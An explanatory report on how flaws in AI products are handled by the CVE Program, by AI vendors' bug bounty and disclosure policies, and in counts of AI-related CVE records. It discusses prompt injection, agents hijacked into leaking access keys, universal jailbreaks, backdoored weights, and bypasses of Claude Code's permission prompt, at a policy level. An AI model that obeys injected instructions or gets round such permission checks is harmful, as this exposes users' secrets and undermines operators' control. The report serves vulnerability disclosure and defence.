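A finder who disagrees with a refusal can dispute it under rule 4.6. The CNA should try to settle the matter with those involved before the program's formal dispute procedure applies. Until August 2026, the finder of an undisclosed flaw had to take this route even if the vendor admitted the flaw but didn't want to give it a CVE number. Such a finder can now go straight to a CNA of last resort.

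The 72-hour deadlines apply only once a flaw is public. This gives a frustrated finder a reason to publish early, which can harm users if no fix is ready.

A flaw can also have a CVE ID even if the vendor objects, and its record may then carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), Board members disagreed that October about how to handle records that stay disputed permanently. Some wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final ruling, while others preferred to show both positions and let users decide according to their own circumstances. Even a disputed record gives operators a reason to investigate.

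### Whether a model can have a CVE ID

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, do nothing by themselves, so the exploitable flaws are in the software around them. That software includes the framework, which loads the file of weights and runs the model, and the application, which is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent.

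NVIDIA, a maker of AI chips and software, sorts the CVE IDs that people propose for models into flaws in frameworks and applications, supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data. In its view, CVE is generally the right tool only for the flaws in frameworks and applications. It proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have an ID:

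- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and repair it?

NVIDIA almost always answers no to both questions. If someone copies a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, the service should have limited access. If a program runs malicious code while opening a model file, the fault is in the framework or the file format, and converting the file to a safer format removes the risk. If a user tricks the model into giving a forbidden answer, the model has worked as trained and the application has failed to catch the input.

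NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form. The database works as designed, and the blame belongs to the application that passed the input on. The comparison is weaker than it looks because language models lack the firm separation between commands and data that largely solved the problem for databases. The application's developer can therefore limit the damage but can't remove the cause.

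Memorised data is also hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's view that the flaw lies outside the weights. One remedy NVIDIA recommends is differential privacy, which usually means adding noise during training, and this changes the weights.

The opposing view, that only the violated security property matters and not the mechanism, has a good basis in the CVE Program's text. NVIDIA's summary of the definition mentions confidentiality, integrity and availability but leaves out the part about violating a security policy. NVIDIA's first question also requires that the model failed at its intended function, a condition that isn't in the rules. Under the rules, CNAs should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability even though it works exactly as its designers intended.

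The rules also allow IDs for flaws that no one can fix (4.2.7) and for flaws that affect more than one product. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. Each vulnerable implementation must get its own ID if there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification; otherwise, a single ID must cover them all. This rule could matter for shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to other software.

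NVIDIA's practical argument is stronger than its reading of the definition. If there were a CVE ID for the fact that models can be manipulated, a scanner would raise the same alert for every model an operator has, and the operator could do nothing about it. The argument doesn't apply to differences between versions. If one release of a model obeys hidden instructions far more often than the next, an operator who has pinned the older release would want to know, and the problem would be specific enough to pass NVIDIA's second question.

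The two views mostly lead to the same conclusion about agents. Claude Code and similar tools are applications, and NVIDIA holds that any CVE ID for an attack through the model should be assigned to the application. A vendor therefore can't use NVIDIA's argument to refuse an ID for a flaw in its coding agent.

### The AI working group's guidance

AI and vulnerability specialists formed the CVE Program's AI working group in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The CVE Program (2024) reported that by December the group had 30 members, though attendance varied, and had prepared a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI.

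The survey asked members for their views and for specific cases where they would assign an ID. The CVE Program (2025) described the results that January as "surprisingly mixed". If specialists disagree about such cases, two vendors acting in good faith could reach opposite decisions about similar flaws. The group was also trying to agree on terms, including how a model, a system, an architecture and parameters differ.

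Around this time the group was drafting a document on the program's position for the Board to review, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. By 1 October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to that day's minutes, the playbook covered prompt injection and deserialisation bugs, in which opening a file can run an attacker's code. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

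This is close to NVIDIA's position, but "most" allows exceptions. The Board asked for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. It also supported adding case studies to the CVE website. A draft doesn't bind any CNA, so the Operational Rules remained the authority.

### CWE-1427 and its mapping note

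CWE entries describe weaknesses, while CVE records describe vulnerabilities. The main CWE entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, which applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. It falls under CWE-77, the older class for command injection.

The entry includes a mapping note, which advises people on when to use it. They should check that the weakness lies in how the product neutralises input while it builds the prompt. A different CWE may be needed if the main problem is one of these:

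- The product inadvertently put sensitive information into the prompt
- The product built the prompt from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection
- The user jailbroke the model

In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text comes from something the model reads, such as a web page or a comment, instead of from the user's message. This is probably the greater danger for agents, so the note steers people away from CWE-1427 in some of the cases where they would most expect to use it.

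CNAs don't always follow this advice strictly. One CVE record, republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, covers a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task list. The record cites CWE-1427 and lists three ranges of affected versions, so GitLab's users could check whether they had the flaw. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix cites both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

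The choice of CWE doesn't decide whether a flaw gets a CVE ID. Since August 2026, a CNA that can't yet determine a flaw's type or cause may publish the record without that information (5.1.7.1), so uncertainty about whether an attack is direct or indirect is not a reason to refuse an ID.

### Five flaws under the rules

The following results are a reading of the CVE Program's rules, not decisions by a CNA.

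| Flaw | Does it qualify? | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| A parsing bug in an agent's network filter lets traffic reach forbidden addresses | Yes | 4.1, 4.1.6, 4.2.2.2 |
| An agent reads a hostile comment and leaks an access key | Usually | 4.1, 4.1.2, 4.1.3 |
| A hosted model tends to follow instructions in whatever it reads | Not by itself, though a vulnerable application can | 4.1, 4.1.2, 4.2.14 |
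| A user jailbreaks a model and gets forbidden text | Usually not | 4.1.2, 4.1.6 |
| Someone has poisoned a model's weights | At the CNA's discretion | 4.1.7, 4.1.8 |

The network filter is the easiest case. The operator has specified which addresses the agent may contact, and a programming error lets someone violate that explicit policy. The vendor might describe the filter as an imperfect extra defence, but rule 4.1.6 makes an exception for a specific vulnerability in an implementation. Operators on older versions must update, which is a reason to disclose the flaw. If the vendor also offers the filter as a separate library, the agent and the library share one ID because they share the vulnerable code (4.2.13). The record should then list both as affected, since an operator who searches for the agent may not know about the library.

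The leaked key gives an outsider access to a secret, which is a loss of confidentiality. The policy is implicit, but few people would deny that a stranger shouldn't be able to get the project's keys by writing a comment. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid bounties for flaws of this kind, but the flaws received no CVE IDs.

A vendor's best reply is that the user chose to give the agent both the key and the comments. If the user did so by changing a default despite clear documentation, the CNA should not treat the change as a vulnerability (4.1.3.5). If the product gave the agent both by default, the rules on insecure defaults apply, and "the user could have changed it" is a poor defence. A vendor that changes the default to address a vulnerability also weakens its case for refusing an ID, because other CNAs should then agree that a vulnerability exists (4.1.3.6).

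It is harder to get a CVE ID for a model's general tendency to follow instructions, even though hosting does not disqualify a flaw. Rule 4.1 requires an instance of a weakness in a product, and a tendency that all language models share is closer to a CWE class. Hijacking a chatbot may also have no security impact, for instance if the chatbot has no tools, no secrets and only one user.

The better reading of rule 4.2.14 is that each vulnerable application gets its own CVE ID, because a chatbot without tools is a reasonably secure use of a model. If models offered no secure way to process untrusted text, the rule would call for a single ID covering them all. This reading may not be permanent, because CNAs may recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change (4.1.13), as they have for products that send data over a network without encryption.

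A jailbreak usually doesn't qualify for a CVE, for two reasons. First, the text it produces may break the vendor's content rules, but it doesn't give the user access to anyone else's data or stop the service. Second, the safeguards' failure to block the request counts as imperfect detection under rule 4.1.6. The case would be different if a coding error switched the safeguards off for every request in a certain format, or if the forbidden output contained another customer's files. The CVE Program deals with the security of products, which mostly excludes harm from what a model tells its own user, so these rules treat instructions for making a weapon as a lesser matter than a leaked password.

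If an attacker plants a backdoor in the weights of a model that people already use, the CNA may treat this as a vulnerability (4.1.8). The affected file is identifiable, and replacing it with a clean copy removes the problem. NVIDIA also accepts that a CVE ID for a model may be justified in one case, when deliberately poisoned training data has created a backdoor, though it often prefers supply-chain checks that confirm where a file came from. If the attacker instead published a new model that was malicious from the start, there was no legitimate product to modify, and the nearest rule is 4.1.7, which forbids CNAs to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

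### The 2026 forum and the pilot for AI companies

The CVE Program's main events on AI in 2026 were about flaws that AI tools find in other people's software, not flaws in AI products. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its forum on 30 July, where most of the discussion was about the volume and quality of reports. In the program's notes, risks from AI products appear mainly in a short list of survey answers, including prompt attacks, data leakage and immature AI libraries.

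Participants complained about reports that showed no security impact or ignored what a product was designed to protect against. These complaints are relevant to AI products because a vendor is sometimes right when it says its product works as intended. Finders can turn to a CNA of last resort when a vendor declines to assign an ID. Daniel Larson of CISA said these CNAs have growing queues, often work from incomplete technical information and depend on overloaded suppliers to confirm it.

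Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that CISA has also called for AI companies to work more closely with the CVE Program. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign IDs to flaws that their models discover. The pilot runs for six months, after which the program will decide whether to continue, change or end it.

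A participating company must have people validate each finding, provide evidence that others can reproduce, and notify the supplier before publication. Where feasible, it must also propose a fix or another remedy. It may not assign an ID if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA, and may assign the ID itself if no CNA has done so after 72 hours.

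Nearly all of the pilot's detailed requirements concern how a company should deal with the suppliers of software in which it has found flaws, which suggests that the pilot doesn't cover the AI companies' own products. One sentence in the pilot document could suggest otherwise, because it describes the focus as research on "frontier labs' products and applications". The pilot recommends a CVE ID for every publicly disclosed qualifying flaw, regardless of severity. It adds no duty to disclose flaws that outsiders report in a participant's own AI products, and those flaws remain subject to the ordinary rules.

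## What AI vendors' reporting policies accept and pay for

Under the CVE rules, the vendor is usually the first to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability. Many vendors state in advance which reports they will consider, in a disclosure policy or bug bounty rules. Finders can also learn from these documents how much they might be paid for a flaw and when the vendor will allow them to publish it.

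*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares the policies of 264 AI vendors. Its title is a quote from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google separates security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which usually call for protections around a feature that stays switched on. A vendor that classifies a flaw as an abuse risk can therefore pay for the report and still have no fix to announce.

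### How the survey worked

Piao and colleagues took their vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner. They used nine AI-related categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms, and left out companies that only sell AI consulting or put a chatbot on their website. The lists favour established products. A preliminary look at smaller vendors that build on other companies' AI suggested that their policies did not yet address AI flaws, so the industry as a whole may be less prepared than the sample.

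For each vendor, the researchers searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They found 168 policy documents and divided them into 1,011 parts under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI flaws. The researchers extracted 422 passages from those vendors' policies and labelled each by topic.

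To check the labels, two researchers independently coded 100 randomly chosen passages and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If p is the share of passages on which they agreed and c is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). They got 0.816, so if chance alone would have produced 20 per cent agreement, for example, they agreed on about 85 per cent of passages. This agreement is good, but one researcher then coded the remaining passages alone, so a count in the results could easily be off by one or two.

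The team also collected older versions of the 48 vendors' policies, mostly from the Internet Archive, and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

### How many vendors accept reports

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting a flaw, though about a quarter of those had a web page about their security. Another 21 (about 8 per cent) offered only a contact address, about 16 per cent had a disclosure programme that did not pay, and about 40 per cent ran a bug bounty. Ten of the bounties were private, and only invited researchers could see their rules.

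Piao and colleagues compare the 64 per cent of AI vendors that have some channel for reporting flaws with the 72 per cent of Fortune 100 companies that run a bug bounty. Only 40 per cent of the AI vendors run a bounty, so comparing bounties alone widens the gap from 8 percentage points to 32. But the Fortune 100 are among the largest companies in the United States and many AI vendors are young, which may explain some of the gap.

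Only 8 per cent of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of data science and machine learning platforms. The researchers suggest that such platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a chatbot on the open internet. This might explain why the platforms receive fewer reports, but anyone who finds a flaw in one still needs a way to report it.

The 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws made up 18 per cent of the sample. Among model providers, 48 per cent mentioned them. Vendors that did not mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them, since a general policy on data theft can cover theft through a chatbot.

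### Which AI flaws the policies cover

Among the policies that mention AI flaws, acceptance depends heavily on the type of flaw. The counts below are how many times a policy listed each type as in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of system security (six types combined) | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction, or copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
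| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination, or confident false statements | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Elsewhere in their paper, Piao and colleagues give 42 per cent for harmful output and 17 per cent for hallucination, but the percentages here match their counts.

Most of these vendor counts are small. If two of the ten vendors that accept prompt injection reports rejected them instead, the share accepting them would fall from 71 to 57 per cent. Those ten are about 4 per cent of the vendors surveyed, so it would be wrong to conclude that 71 per cent of AI companies accept such reports.

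The difference between 91 and 71 per cent may partly reflect wording. The first row covers results, such as access to another customer's data, whereas prompt injection is a method. If hidden text makes an assistant reveal another customer's files, one vendor might list the flaw under data access and another under prompt injection. Vendors accept AI flaws most readily when they describe the flaws by the security goal an attacker violates, which is also how the CVE rules define a vulnerability. A finder may therefore do better to report "an outsider can read private files" than "prompt injection".

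### Why vendors exclude some flaws

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws with no demonstrated impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five required that a flaw be reproducible, which can be difficult because a model may answer the same input differently. Four considered the risk low and accepted it, and two excluded flaws they could not patch directly.

The argument about impact is strongest for jailbreaks. Google told finders that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. The CVE rules also require a security impact, so limited impact is a sensible reason to exclude most jailbreaks from a security programme. This reason doesn't apply to prompt injection, which usually harms someone other than the attacker.

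The argument that a flaw can't be patched is weaker, since CNAs may assign CVE IDs to flaws that no one can fix. OpenAI relied on it in bounty rules from before March 2025, reasoning that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sending finders to a feedback form instead. This may be a good reason to give such reports to researchers rather than to the engineers who repair code, but operators should still be told, because they need a warning most when no fix is coming.

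Accepting a low risk raises a similar problem. Piao and colleagues quote GitHub accepting one such risk as "a security/usability trade-off". GitHub can reasonably make that choice for its own systems, but an operator with more sensitive data might choose differently if it knew about the risk.

### Three kinds of vendor

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors (17 per cent) tell finders how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and provide definitions, examples or test guides. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and NVIDIA, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.

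The 115 vendors (44 per cent) in the "silent" profile have policies that don't mention AI flaws. Forty-nine of them host their policies on a bounty platform. Two of the largest platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have added AI flaws to their report categories, so a finder can report one without knowing whether the vendor will consider it.

The name of the third profile, "restrictive", is somewhat misleading. Of its 103 vendors (39 per cent), 96 are the companies with no reporting channel. Only seven explicitly refused reports about AI, and one of these, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. These seven and the 46 proactive vendors total 53, five more than the 48 said to mention AI flaws, so the 18 per cent figure is approximate.

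### What the bounties pay

Only 33 bounty programmes had public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty of them used the same price list for AI flaws as for all others. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of comparable severity, and four paid less. No programme's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional flaw.

Vendors that publish prices for AI flaws therefore don't generally treat them as less important than other flaws. But the sample excludes programmes that reject reports of AI flaws or pay nothing for them, and a published maximum is a poor guide to what a typical finder receives.

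### How the policies have changed

The first change Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. They date the second, Asana's decision to accept reports of prompt injection, to June 2020 in one passage and March 2020 in another. Both dates seem early for prompt injection, which became widely discussed only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the start of this timeline is not very reliable.

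Seven companies updated their policies on AI in 2023, at least twenty did so in 2024, and more than fifteen had done so in 2025 by August. Thirty-eight per cent of the changes were to what was in scope, twice the share that were to what was out of scope.

Vendors' reporting policies have often lagged well behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to accept reports of such attacks, in 2023. Policies also cover different problems from those that reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of about 320 public incidents involving the surveyed vendors, but only about 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. However, the incident data comes largely from the media, so it is unlikely to include security flaws that vendors fix quietly.

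### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

The survey ended in August 2025, and some of its classifications are out of date. OpenAI has since opened a paid programme for the AI reports it used to send to an unpaid channel. The largest vendors now run several programmes with different rules.

| Programme | Main subject | Who can take part | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Flaws in its infrastructure and products | Public | $100,000 |
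| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other forms of abuse | Public | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards | Private | $50,000 |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Public | The rules state no maximum |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| Google AI bounty | Harmful actions, data theft and some lesser flaws | Public | $30,000 |

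OpenAI raised its maximum security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in *Security on the path to AGI*. On 25 March 2026, it launched a safety bounty for risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). This bounty covers agents that an attacker's text can hijack into leaking a user's data or taking a harmful action. The two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, which could greatly affect the finder's payment, because the safety programme pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

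OpenAI requires that a hijacking succeed at least 50 per cent of the time. The threshold helps its staff reproduce reports, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can try more than once. If an attack works 20 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who plants ten hostile messages has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). OpenAI may consider reports outside its list case by case, but someone who reports an attack below the threshold can't count on being paid.

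Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The company moved its unpaid disclosure programme into the bounty in May 2026. Anthropic (the rules of 7 May 2026) excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks finders to email them to a separate address. It also describes two limits that affect users of Claude Code:

- Anthropic was working on a broad repair for flaws that let commands bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, and expected to close many new reports of such flaws as duplicates
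- If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software then runs those files, Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility

An operator who read the bounty rules could therefore have learned that Anthropic knew of unfixed ways to bypass the permission prompt. Few operators would think to look there, because companies write bounty rules for people who search for flaws.

Under the same rules, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. The product can then stay unchanged, and operators may learn of the risk only from a new paragraph in the manual. If the risk comes from a default setting, that paragraph can also help the vendor justify declining a CVE ID.

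In 2023, Google published a list of the AI reports it would accept. It excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, and sent copyright complaints to a separate channel for content issues (Google, 2023). About two years later, it created a dedicated AI bounty. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, two Google managers admitted that the scope of its earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear". By then, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products.

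Google's new programme pays according to what an attacker can achieve. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take harmful actions, $15,000 for extracting sensitive data and up to $5,000 for lesser flaws such as model theft. Bonuses can raise the top payment to $30,000. Google excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections that affect only content, according to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. This boundary is more useful than accepting or rejecting all prompt injections, because it depends on the harm.

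Microsoft made more AI-related policy changes than any other vendor in the survey, mostly to its reward criteria and amounts. Its severity table for AI flaws gives finders some idea of how the company will judge a report. The table defines adversarial perturbation, for example, as input that causes a highly unexpected output every time. Like OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold, this definition favours flaws that staff can reproduce.

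### The private market for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties but offer large sums elsewhere for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful questions rather than one. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants receive a set of biological questions and try to get detailed answers past the company's filters. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* describes a similar private programme, whose reward rose from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026.

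Vendors that exclude jailbreaks from public programmes may still consider them important. A fixed set of questions lets staff compare results, and restricted entry keeps the number of reports manageable. Without these limits, a vendor could receive thousands of reports of rude chatbot replies.

Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can say that the programme exists and that they take part, but need permission to discuss any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Long-term secrecy is easy to defend for a method of extracting biological weapons information, since the method might work on another company's model. But the agreement also covers information about the models and safeguards, so outsiders can't easily check how often the safeguards failed or how long a repair took.

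A finder who doesn't want to sign can use a public form for universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Public vulnerability reporting* provides.

### When the finder may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask people who find ordinary security flaws to wait before disclosing them. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written notice from Anthropic. Its bounty rules of May 2026 repeat this condition. Neither document sets a deadline for Anthropic to reply, so on a literal reading Anthropic could delay publication indefinitely.

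OpenAI's older bounty rules were more specific. Finders had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of the report. Under its CVE assignment policy of November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI asks finders to keep quiet while it works on a fix, and will agree a timetable for publication with them once there is a fix or a sufficient mitigation. This is reasonable when a fix arrives promptly, but the policy doesn't cover what finders should do if OpenAI takes a year.

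These clauses can also keep a flaw from getting a CVE ID, unless the finder can request one without agreeing to such terms. The CVE Program has required that option since August 2026. Anthropic has been a CNA since 28 July 2026, according to Callahan in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. If finders could request a CVE ID from Anthropic only through a form that required silence until the company gave written permission, Anthropic would break that rule and lose its right of first refusal.

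When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' products, it generally does not take part in their bounty programmes and prefers to report by email or through a private channel on GitHub. This lets it avoid bounty terms like those outsiders accept when they report flaws to OpenAI for a reward.

Google's commitment to publish reports that earn $10,000 or more applies to its main bounty programme. If Google used the same threshold for its AI programme, it would publish a $15,000 report of data theft but not a $5,000 report of model theft. A payment threshold is simple, but operators may also need to know about flaws that earn smaller bounties.

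### What the vendors promise to tell operators

OpenAI has the most detailed policy on CVE IDs. It generally assigns them to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, such as a program that runs on a customer's computer. Public CVE entries link to OpenAI's advisories, and OpenAI lists them on a disclosure page. An operator of such software should therefore get a CVE ID and an explanation of the flaw.

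OpenAI generally doesn't reserve a CVE ID for flaws on its own servers, which is hard to reconcile with the CVE Program's recommendation to assign one whenever others need to assess their risk. The recommendation isn't binding and OpenAI's wording allows exceptions, but customers of a hosted service can't rely on receiving an ID.

Two other exclusions could leave operators unaware of flaws. OpenAI's policy doesn't cover flaws that its own staff find through standard internal security processes. It also excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks and policy bypasses. Prompt injection is not on this list, but OpenAI's safety bounty covers agent hijacking, so a finder can't be sure whether a prompt injection flaw would qualify for an ID.

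Anthropic promises neither an advisory nor a CVE ID in its bounty rules or its disclosure policy. It offers to credit the finder publicly, but only "to the extent we choose to make a public disclosure". As a new CNA, it must have a public place for advisories, but it doesn't have to publish one for each flaw.

Google and Microsoft's 2024 commitments on cloud services go further than OpenAI's policy for critical flaws, but not for less serious ones.

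### Legal protection for finders

Even a well-meaning finder may break computer-crime laws by testing another company's systems. Vendors can reduce this risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18 per cent of the others. Vendors with AI rules tend to have more complete policies overall, so the difference doesn't mean that AI led them to add the clause.

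Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its policy in good faith, but reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith. A finder who publishes without written notice would break the research guidelines and might lose this protection. This gives even a finder who doesn't care about the bounty some reason to follow the publication clause.

Vendors differ in how they protect people who research their models. Under its older bounty rules, OpenAI paid nothing for most model safety issues but explicitly extended the safe harbour to people who studied them. Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models from its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* but invites people to report jailbreaks by email. Its safe harbour protects research "in accordance with this Policy", so someone who finds a jailbreak may reasonably wonder whether it covers them. Anthropic could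 remove the doubt by explicitly extending the safe harbour to this research, as OpenAI did.

An AI vendor's safe harbour binds only that vendor. If a finder's test of an agent reaches a third party's service, that company may still object. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem by requiring tests that involve MCP to comply with third parties' terms.

### How vendors handle reports in practice

Vendors can treat people who report flaws better than their policies suggest. The survey put Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, in its silent group because Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws. Yet Cursor had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent, and had published an advisory. Anthropic doesn't promise advisories in its policies either, but NIST's vulnerability database lists a command-injection flaw in Claude Code with a link to a vendor advisory.

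Vendors can also handle reports worse than their policies suggest. Piao and colleagues cite the case of Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, who tried to report a flaw in several companies' commercial language models that let hidden characters change how the models read a text. They received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to acknowledge a report within three business days, but a vendor can acknowledge a report and then reject it or leave it unresolved.

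The policies also don't show how vendors use their discretion. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to make decisions about severity, payment or good faith, and their rules don't say how many AI reports they accepted, rejected or closed as duplicates. Two vendors with identical rules could therefore treat the same report differently.

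## What the CVE list records about AI products

A vendor's policy doesn't reliably show how the vendor handles reports, but the CVE list is public. Since 2025, several groups have counted its records about AI products. Their totals for 2024 range from 4 to 1,583, mostly because they define an AI flaw differently.

### Sorting 128,000 records

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. In this "actor-critic" system, one agent proposes a category for a record and another checks the proposal. The numbers in the last column below are calculated from Maugeri's percentages.

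| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain: conventional flaws in software used to build or run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: attacks aimed at a model's behaviour, such as prompt injection | 0.52% | 670 |

Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate for this sorting. Even a low rate would matter, because almost all the records are unrelated to AI. If the system wrongly labelled 0.5 per cent of the 126,000 non-AI records as AI-related, those 630 mistakes would make up nearly a third of the roughly 2,000 records it found. The checking agent should catch some mistakes, but two agents running on similar models may make the same ones.

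Maugeri then matched the adversarial records to a NIST taxonomy of attacks. The taxonomy's 2025 edition covers prompt injection, attacks on agents and supply chain attacks, among others, according to a presentation by NIST's Apostol Vassilev. Maugeri saw more effort to disclose adversarial flaws from 2024 onwards. He also found some of NIST's categories underrepresented, and called for more research on them and more detailed CVE records.

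*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 CVE entries for software in the language model supply chain and classes 98 of them, or 18.5 per cent, as specific to language models. In 54 of the 98, the software mishandled a resource such as a model file, a prompt template or a dataset. Many of the AI-specific flaws on the list are therefore in the code around a model. Attacks on models themselves may be rarer on the list partly because some vendors, including NVIDIA, think a model should almost never have a CVE ID.

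### Why the counts differ

TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, published a larger count in 2026. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues used keywords to find candidate records and a language model to check them. They found 6,086 AI-related CVE records from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, or 4.42 per cent of all CVE records that year, up from 3.87 per cent in 2024.

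For 2021 to 2025, their yearly figures give an AI share of 3.3 per cent, about twice Maugeri's. Graphics hardware may explain much of the gap. More than half of the 6,086 records concern GPUs, the graphics chips that also run AI models, or their drivers and related software. Some of these drivers also run on computers used only for games. Without this category, the AI share for 2018 to 2025 falls from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent.

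The two counts may also cover different periods. Girnus and colleagues list 167,160 records of all kinds for 2021 to 2025, about 39,000 more than Maugeri examined. Maugeri may have excluded some records, or he may have stopped collecting early in 2025, which would leave out most of the year with the highest AI share.

The lowest count comes from Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025), which includes only flaws specific to AI. It lists four records for 2024, all of them prompt injection, and 13 for the first part of 2025. The company criticises Wallarm, which sells security for application programming interfaces (APIs), for reporting over 400 AI flaws in 2024. In its view, Wallarm included almost any flaw connected with an API. Girnus and colleagues counted 1,583 for the same year.

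The broad definition is more useful to an operator deciding what to update, because a stolen password does the same harm whether the attacker used a prompt or an ordinary web flaw. MITRE's CWE catalogue also has a category for general software weaknesses in products that use or support AI. One example is path traversal, in which an attacker makes a program open a file outside its intended folder. However, someone who wants to know whether prompt injection reaches the CVE list needs a narrow count, because thousands of GPU records would hide the answer.

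Ordinary flaws are common even in records about AI. In the 664 records for which Girnus and colleagues had CWE data, the most frequent type was cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. CWE-1427, the main entry for prompt injection, isn't among the ten most frequent. However, the 664 are only 11 per cent of their records, and CNAs sometimes file prompt injection under an older type.

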